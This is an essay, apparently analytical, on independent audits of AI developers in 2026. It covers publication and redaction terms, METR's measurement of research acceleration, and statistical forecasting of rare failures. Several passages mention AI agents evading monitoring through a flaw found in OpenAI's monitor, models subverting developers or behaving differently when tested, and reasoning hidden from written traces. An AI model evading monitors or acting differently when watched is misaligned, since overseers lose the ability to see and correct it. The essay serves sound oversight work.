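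A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law might have to require it. The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which twice invited the team back and supplied more data each time. But the objection to the arrangement is reasonable, because a company with more to hide could have ended the investigation after the first two days.

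### A specialist's review

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has piloted a narrower kind of review of an Anthropic risk report. The assessor sees all the confidential data behind the developer's judgment of chemical and biological risk, asks follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* recommends this approach as a minimum for major releases.

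A specialist reviewer can judge things that a general reviewer would have to take on trust, such as whether a model's advice would help in a real laboratory, and can also bring its own tests. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If a model scored 80 per cent on the questions that developers might have seen and 60 per cent on private ones of equal difficulty, the developer might have trained it on the first set, deliberately or not. SecureBio also gives companies only summary scores, so that they can't target individual questions.

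A review limited to biological risk provides no evidence about sabotage or about how a company monitors its agents. A developer that invites a specialist for one subject may also leave another without any outside review. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final version to assess for several risks, including the risk of the model acting autonomously, but it disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

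Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel weapon of this kind. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agreed that this was likely, judging from the public evidence, but noted that the conclusion relied on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons. An outside check would have been especially useful here because nobody can re-run an expert's opinion as they could a coding test.

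Anthropic's regular risk report from August 2026 is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside review but had not used it when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

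### Who gets reviewed

METR's list of its risk assessments, which runs to September 2026, has 22 entries. METR carried out 19 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three are its independent tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Eighteen of the 19 concern only OpenAI or Anthropic. The remaining one is the report on four companies, which is the only entry that covers Google or Meta. The list has no report on xAI's models, although xAI also gives METR access.

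The published reviews are therefore a poor sample of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic may have invited more scrutiny because they were more confident of the results, in which case unreviewed developers could be worse. Or they may have closer ties to METR, or more staff to answer its questions. The reviews don't show which explanation is right, because they contain almost no information about the companies that did not take part.

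Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees embarrassed the company because it disclosed the original answers and let METR examine how it had used them. A developer that relied on its executives' private impressions would have had weaker evidence and attracted no criticism. Anyone comparing companies by the number of published faults would reward the secretive ones, which partly supports METR's worry about discouraging disclosure. Requiring every developer to undergo the same review would address this problem better than criticizing the companies that volunteer more gently.

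Companies also choose which parts of their work outsiders examine. The Hugging Face investigators could ask for more data but could not widen the agreed questions. Reviewers had more influence when they knew what was missing. METR's question about training pressure and the request for fuller transcripts both succeeded, with the developer's cooperation in each case.

Anthropic has since had incidents of its own and has committed to working with METR on an independent review of them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked the company whether it would publish METR's findings in full and by what date.

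## Contracts, redactions and surveys: what the public gets to see

How much the public learns from METR's review of Anthropic's incidents will depend largely on the publication terms that the two organisations agree.

### Veto, redaction, withdrawal and notice

A veto lets the developer block an entire report. Anthropic had one over METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic redacted nothing. They made minor changes after the company commented on a draft, but none to their conclusions. An unused veto can still affect what authors write, because they know about it. Nothing suggests that the veto softened this review, but readers couldn't tell if it had.

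The effect of redaction depends on what the developer may remove. If it may remove any non-public information, it can redact nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company. It could then remove the evidence for an unfavourable conclusion and leave the conclusion looking like an opinion. A right to remove only customer data is much harder to abuse.

METR let the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report withdraw silently, an option that works like a veto for each company over its own part of the shared report. A silent withdrawal is harder to notice than a redaction because it leaves no visible gap in the text.

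The evaluator's main protection against these controls is the right to give notice that something is missing. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, and 20 of them describe a serious fault. Developers redact the fault from 10 of those 20, and redact harmless trade secrets from 20 of the other 80. Without notices, readers see 90 reports that mention no serious fault, and developers have redacted one from 10 of these (11 per cent). With notices, readers can tell that 60 of the 90 are complete and 30 are not, and developers have redacted a serious fault from a third of the incomplete ones.

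A bare notice that material was removed is also unfair to some developers. In this invented example, 20 of the 30 companies under suspicion had removed only harmless secrets. The evaluator can clear them by adding whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions, so a good contract allows both statements.

### What METR could publish

METR's terms have varied a good deal within a year. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the terms for its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms for an exercise in which METR and Redwood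 Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring.

| Engagement | Could the developer block the report? | What could it redact? | What could METR say about redactions? | What is missing from the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions | Some supporting details |
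| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | The parties agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing independently | Most of the detail in a 61-page report |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | METR stated that there were none | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's automated research, November 2026 | METR mentions no veto | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it significantly | Analysis of bottlenecks and some key findings |
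| Embedded work at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | No | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | What kind of material is missing, and whether METR accepts the reason | No separate report by 5 November |

The contract terms alone are a poor guide to how much the public learned. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing, while the November assessment lost important evidence even though METR had more rights. The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own document, so it contained fewer new secrets. An evaluator with deeper access will usually collect more material that the developer wants to remove.

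The November redaction right was also wider than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier for METR's embedded team. The assessment had been under way for several months, so it may have started under older terms. A report clearly covered by the narrower terms would be a fairer test of Anthropic's announcement.

METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This was a serious loss, because whether the faster rate continues depends on what might slow the work down. Readers can therefore check parts of METR's account of the recent past better than its reasons for worrying about next year.

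Developers also redact their own reports. An outside reviewer who has read both versions can judge whether the public one misleads, and needs to reveal very little to do so. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, it had a version with five passages that the public one lacked (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR also commented on the redactions in the public version of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

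### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to competitors.

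The two sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but in AI evaluations the confidential information can include evidence that a system is dangerous.

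Anthropic replied that Reuters's description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

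The second part of OpenAI's reply doesn't match the terms of the summer's monitoring exercise. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations. They expected more transparency in future, so OpenAI may have been describing its newer terms.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. OpenAI had already tried something similar to the first measure when it accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. An escort protects secrets but makes it much harder for an employee to mention a problem in private. The ban would make leaks less likely, but it would also divide an already small workforce and leave fewer people able to notice that one company's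 safeguards were worse than another's.

METR published its own conditions the day after the Reuters story. According to Reuters' summary, developers should allow private interviews with staff, let assessments appear promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication matters because a developer can reduce the attention a finding gets, even without redacting it, by delaying the report until a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

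### Anthropic's three tiers

When Anthropic announced METR's embedded team on 15 October, it also described three levels of access for evaluators in general.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge this | None |
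| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

METR's team has company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter more than the laptops, since evaluators often need someone to tell them which documents to request.

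The categories that Anthropic can redact from METR's reports include customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR rarely needs the first two to explain a risk, but it sometimes needs architectural details, for instance if a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If Anthropic redacted those details, METR could tell readers that they were missing and that it disagreed with the redaction. Readers would then at least know that the published argument was incomplete.

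Promotion between tiers creates a conflict of interest. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards. Anthropic has good reason to be cautious at first with an organisation whose security it doesn't yet know. But Anthropic will decide on SecureBio's promotion, and SecureBio needs its approval to publish the review. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by basing promotion only on how well an evaluator protects secrets, and by leaving the decision to someone who hasn't read the review.

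### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's agreements

Before these talks became public, evaluators had set out minimum conditions in the open letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed. The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers, control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It had more than 200 signatures by the time of Reuters's October report.

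The terms of METR's embedded work at Anthropic come reasonably close to what the letter requests on findings and access. Retaliation is harder to prevent by contract, because a developer that dislikes a report can let the agreement expire without giving a reason. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

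OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internal workings of models. Of the terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's are the clearest on publication. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. One will cover whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and the other will cover whether models have tried to do so and whether OpenAI would notice. The reports will also list questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

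OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms offer useful protection, but a company that wants to hide an embarrassing result can usually find confidential information in it to justify a redaction.

Under a more unusual clause, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

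Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test before starting a training run. Apollo can report a gap in the test log, but if the only evidence is the engineer's word, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim, and the request itself may reveal who made it. The rule reasonably keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but it works worst for problems that left no written record, which is where an auditor most needs interviews.

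OpenAI employees also have reason to be careful. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in October, the same week that David Robinson resigned. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, and he said publicly that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough. The dismissals alone don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a concern, but they may still discourage employees from speaking frankly to outsiders.

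thezvi welcomes the November agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. On the published terms, METR has more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, mainly because of the rule about conversations with staff. Apollo's agreement is a four-month pilot, so OpenAI could still improve the terms before renewing it.

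### Surveys of what companies and evaluators disclose

Contracts cover only the developers that give evaluators access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares a wider group of developers by what they make public. In the 2025 edition, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The indicators range from where a company gets its training data to how people use the finished model.

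The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

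The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages don't measure the same thing. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative, because both were scored on the same indicators in the same year. The index counts whether a company discloses something, not whether the information is true or the practice safe, so a developer could earn a point for accurately describing a weak safeguard.

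*Audit Cards* (Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of context that readers of an evaluation report need: who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The list is based on earlier research, governance frameworks and interviews with people in the field. Most of the existing reports the paper compared with the list left out important parts of it, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

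Little of this information is secret. METR's recent reviews do better than most reports in the study, since they describe METR's access and the redaction terms near the top. METR also tries to mark conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which parts they have to take on trust.

### When secrecy is justified

There is a good case for redaction when publication would help someone cause harm. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing instructions for exploiting it while it still existed would have been reckless. CNA reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Once someone verifies the fixes, most of the danger in publishing the details will be gone, except where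 the same trick might work on another company's system.

Leaks are a realistic risk too. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. But an evaluator that works with several developers holds confidential information from each of them, which makes it an attractive target.

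Trade secrets are a weaker reason for redaction because they overlap with the facts that determine risk. For example, METR asked whether training had penalised Claude for writing down bad intentions. Competitors would like to know how Anthropic trains its models, but nobody can judge whether Claude's written reasoning is trustworthy without some of the same information. An evaluator can often describe such training practices in general terms and leave out the settings a competitor would need to copy them.

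The argument that disclosure could speed up rivals is harder to assess. Publishing a detailed analysis of what does and doesn't limit Anthropic's research could show other companies where to spend their money, which might worsen the race that METR is worried about. Legislators need the same analysis to decide whether to slow that race. Anthropic may have made the right choice about the public version, but it also benefits commercially from that choice, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. This is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic decide what to publish, rather than to publish everything.

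METR also restricts what its own staff can say. METR says that under its confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved know which developer supplied an unreleased model, and everyone else uses a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff shouldn't use non-public information to comment on a company, except in official communications. These rules help to explain why developers trust METR with so much. They also leave a researcher who learns something alarming with hardly any proper way to tell the public except through the official report, which makes the terms for that report more important.

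METR warns its staff against accidentally confirming that they *don't* have access to something. If staff said so whenever they lacked access, people could infer from their silence that they had it. But this rule also makes it harder for the public to learn which developers have turned evaluators away.

Readers can sometimes learn a lot from a redacted report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic's August report revealed much new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. His generally favourable view assumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer with the full text could publicly confirm or correct that assumption if their contract allowed it.

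### Between secrecy and full publication

The simplest compromise is to give the full report to the developer's board. The directors could compare it with the public version and ask why a passage was missing. At companies that signed the White House accord, the new independent board committee would be an obvious recipient. Unlike the public, directors can order a repair. But they have a duty to the company and may agree with the executives that a damaging finding should stay private. The evaluator would therefore still need its right to give notice.

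A government institute or regulator has less reason to protect the company's reputation, and its staff are used to handling secrets. AISI or CAISI could read the full version of an assessment like METR's and advise ministers or officials on it. That arrangement would have suited the bottleneck analysis, which was useful to policymakers but risky to publish. But the institute couldn't force the developer to act, and even a regulator can leave findings unresolved for too long, as the Federal Reserve did at Silicon Valley Bank.

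A deadline like the PCAOB's, after which unresolved criticisms become public, would limit that delay. The PCAOB allows 12 months, which would be far too long for an AI model that the developer may replace sooner. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and that would be a better starting point for faults in safeguards. The parties would have to agree on the deadline and choose someone to verify the repair before the evaluation begins, when neither side knows what the evaluator will find.

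An outside referee with access to the full text could settle disputes over individual passages. The developer would explain why it wanted a passage removed and the evaluator why readers needed it, and the referee would then decide or suggest vaguer wording. For example, the referee might let the evaluator publish that a monitor missed "between 10 and 20 per cent" of attacks instead of listing the attacks. The referee would need the same expertise and security as the evaluator, and few people have both.

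Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short string of characters that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. If a court, a regulator or the developer released the full report years later, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the text was unaltered. The hash would not reveal what was redacted, but a developer might be less willing to demand a misleading redaction if it expected someone to compare the redacted and full versions eventually.

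## Predictions checked against events

An audit's conclusion is partly a forecast. When METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, it was predicting how the model would behave in a huge number of untested uses. Readers can compare a forecast with what happens afterwards, even when the developer has redacted evidence behind it.

### What a clean result leaves possible

Suppose auditors run a model 10,000 times and never see a particular failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

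(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, and a model that failed that often would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million uses. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. The auditors would need 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses.

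Auditors often have fewer independent samples than runs. If they send 100 prompts 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, they have in effect only 100 samples. The bound for new prompts is then closer to 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model doesn't recognise them.

### Forecasting from near misses

Two models can refuse every request in a test even though one comes much closer to complying than the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet occurred. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

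A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. An auditor can estimate it by sending the same query many times or, when the behaviour is one specific answer, by using the model's next-word probabilities.

The next step is to rank the queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests a pattern for the highest values:

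−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimated the constants C and k from the ten highest-scoring queries in a test, then used the formula for much larger values of n.

In a hypothetical test, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. But someone who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

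Small probabilities also add up. If every query has its own elicitation probability, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer give a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared forecasts from small samples of the queries with results from much larger samples. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of concentrating on the highest values.

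| Forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability at the larger scale | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set danger level, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but a few very bad forecasts raise the average, and 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten. An underestimate gives the developer false confidence, and the new method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

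Jones and colleagues also forecast how often an unusual set of instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Their predicted probabilities were off by only 0.05 on average, but the researchers warn that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

The predictions were checked at no more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and a popular model handles far more queries than that. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails. An auditor must define the behaviour before measuring how close the model comes to it, so the method can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

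### Warning thresholds and safety margins

A forecast about one model says little about a more capable successor. Developers therefore set early warning thresholds, which are capability levels below the dangerous one, so that crossing them prompts action in time. The gap between the two levels has to be large enough to cover the progress that will happen before anyone can respond:

margin ≥ rate of progress × (time between tests + time to respond) + measurement error

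Suppose a developer's score on a capability index rises by 1 point a month. The developer tests every three months, needs five months to build new safeguards and can measure the score to within 2 points, so it needs a margin of 10 points (1 × 8 + 2). If progress doubles to 2 points a month, it needs a margin of 18 points. If it kept the old margin, it would have four months to notice and respond instead of eight.

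Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and set a goal of a sixfold safety margin. The company later dropped the margin, saying it was too hard to measure. Without a margin, a company may not discover that a model is dangerous until after building it.

A test can also stop giving warnings because models have reached its maximum score. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, which left the company less confident that the risk was low. Once nearly every new model gets full marks, the developer has to rely more on judgment, staff surveys and indirect measures of productivity.

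### How nuclear engineers estimate rare accidents

Nuclear engineers also need to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list events that could start an accident and trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails. The yearly frequency of one path to disaster is

frequency of the first event × P(main safeguard fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main safeguard failed)

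Suppose, for example, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pumps then fail one time in 100, and the backup pumps fail in one in ten of those cases. This path leads to disaster once in a million years. Adding up all the paths gives the risk for the plant, excluding the risk from any path that nobody listed.

The first large study of this kind, the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each reactor each year. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. A reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down the following year, when American power reactors had operated for a total of well under 1,000 reactor-years. One accident can't disprove a small probability, but it made the panel's warning more credible.

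The panel had also recommended studying precursors, which are real mishaps that could have led to a serious accident but didn't. The NRC began a programme to do so in 1979. Its analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. In the invented example, if the pipe broke and the main pumps failed but the backup worked, the plant would suffer no damage, but the analysts would put the probability of core damage at 10 per cent, because that was the backup's chance of failing. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. It estimated the probability for the hole at Davis-Besse at about six in 1,000.

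Precursors let engineers check a forecast without waiting for a disaster. The first precursor study, published in 1982, examined mishaps from 1969 to 1979 and estimated roughly two to five cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, many times the 1975 figure. INPO, the industry's inspection body, argued that the estimate was much too high, but the two sides could at least argue about specific valves and pumps.

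AI auditors have much less failure data than nuclear engineers, who have records for many similar pumps. Nuclear operators must also report mishaps to the regulator. A frontier model may be obsolete before anyone has collected a comparable record. Its failures are also harder to treat as independent, because every copy has the same weights. Unlike a pump, a model may also perform better when it detects that it is being tested.

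Some of the material for a nuclear-style risk assessment of AI already exists. The nine routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's first sabotage report resemble the beginning of one, but they lack a failure rate for each step. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents. A monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 in total, and a separate system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. To treat the blocked actions as precursors, an analyst would need to estimate what each would have led to if the monitor had missed it, and to know how many similar actions the monitor did miss.

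### A forecast about automated research

Anthropic's assessments of automated research can be checked more fully against later events. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. It based this argument partly on a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6.

METR's May review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It was especially critical of the survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer questions like these accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR reached the same verdict in an updated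 review that took the planned changes into account.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. A company can double its pace of research while humans still run every project, and dangerous capabilities would then arrive sooner than its safety plans assume.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report, but by May it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. As in March, METR had the benefit of hindsight, so its agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 much more than Anthropic's way of reaching it.

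By August the distinction between speeding up research and automating it mattered. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Business Today explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured, so someone who watched only for full autonomy would have seen no change in those six months. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, which is a weakness of the estimate.

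### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's August risk report returned to this subject. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of two was a natural dividing line because an earlier version of Anthropic's policy had defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of past progress in one year.

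Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate of the overall speed-up was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

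In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The two judgments are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low. But a company that waits until it is confident it has crossed the threshold loses some of the time the threshold was supposed to provide.

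If a missed warning would be much worse than a false alarm, the company could avoid this problem by treating the threshold as crossed once the upper end of its estimate passes it. Under this rule, with a central estimate just below two and any reasonable margin of error, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold in August at the latest. However, a very uncertain estimate would trigger expensive precautions early, although this would also give the company a reason to measure more carefully.

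### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published a larger study alongside the review. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had data on unreleased models, training methods, computing power, code output and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi reports that two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring acceleration met them frequently to discuss the data. These meetings probably made the analysis better informed, but they also gave Anthropic's experts many chances to influence how METR interpreted the evidence.

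The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgment by the people who did the work, and they were not unanimous, since Brinsa attributes the estimate to "most" of them.

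A narrower calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The calculation divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one:

acceleration = index points per year since October 2025 ÷ index points per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The interval covers statistical error in the index, while METR's wider range also allows for the index being a poor measure of what matters.

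Other estimates measured different things, so they can't simply be averaged. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October. Outsiders had therefore been judging Anthropic's pace from models that were months behind its best. Without the unreleased models, as thezvi notes, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

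Anthropic's employees gave by far the highest estimates. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If programmers finish their code 12 times faster but still wait two weeks for an experiment to run, the project might finish only slightly sooner.

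| Estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | Pace of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index including unreleased models | Benchmark progress | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documents | Benchmark progress without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
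| Slack polls | Employees' own view of their productivity | About 12 |

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

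If the total pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. A threshold of 2 would then be crossed only if it counted every cause rather than AI's contribution alone. Neither number is precise enough to settle whether the threshold was crossed, and a company could choose whichever definition suited it unless its policy had fixed one in advance.

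Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure properly. They can look at public attempts to measure the effect of AI on researchers, but these disagree. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though it thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That result assumes each line of code was as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

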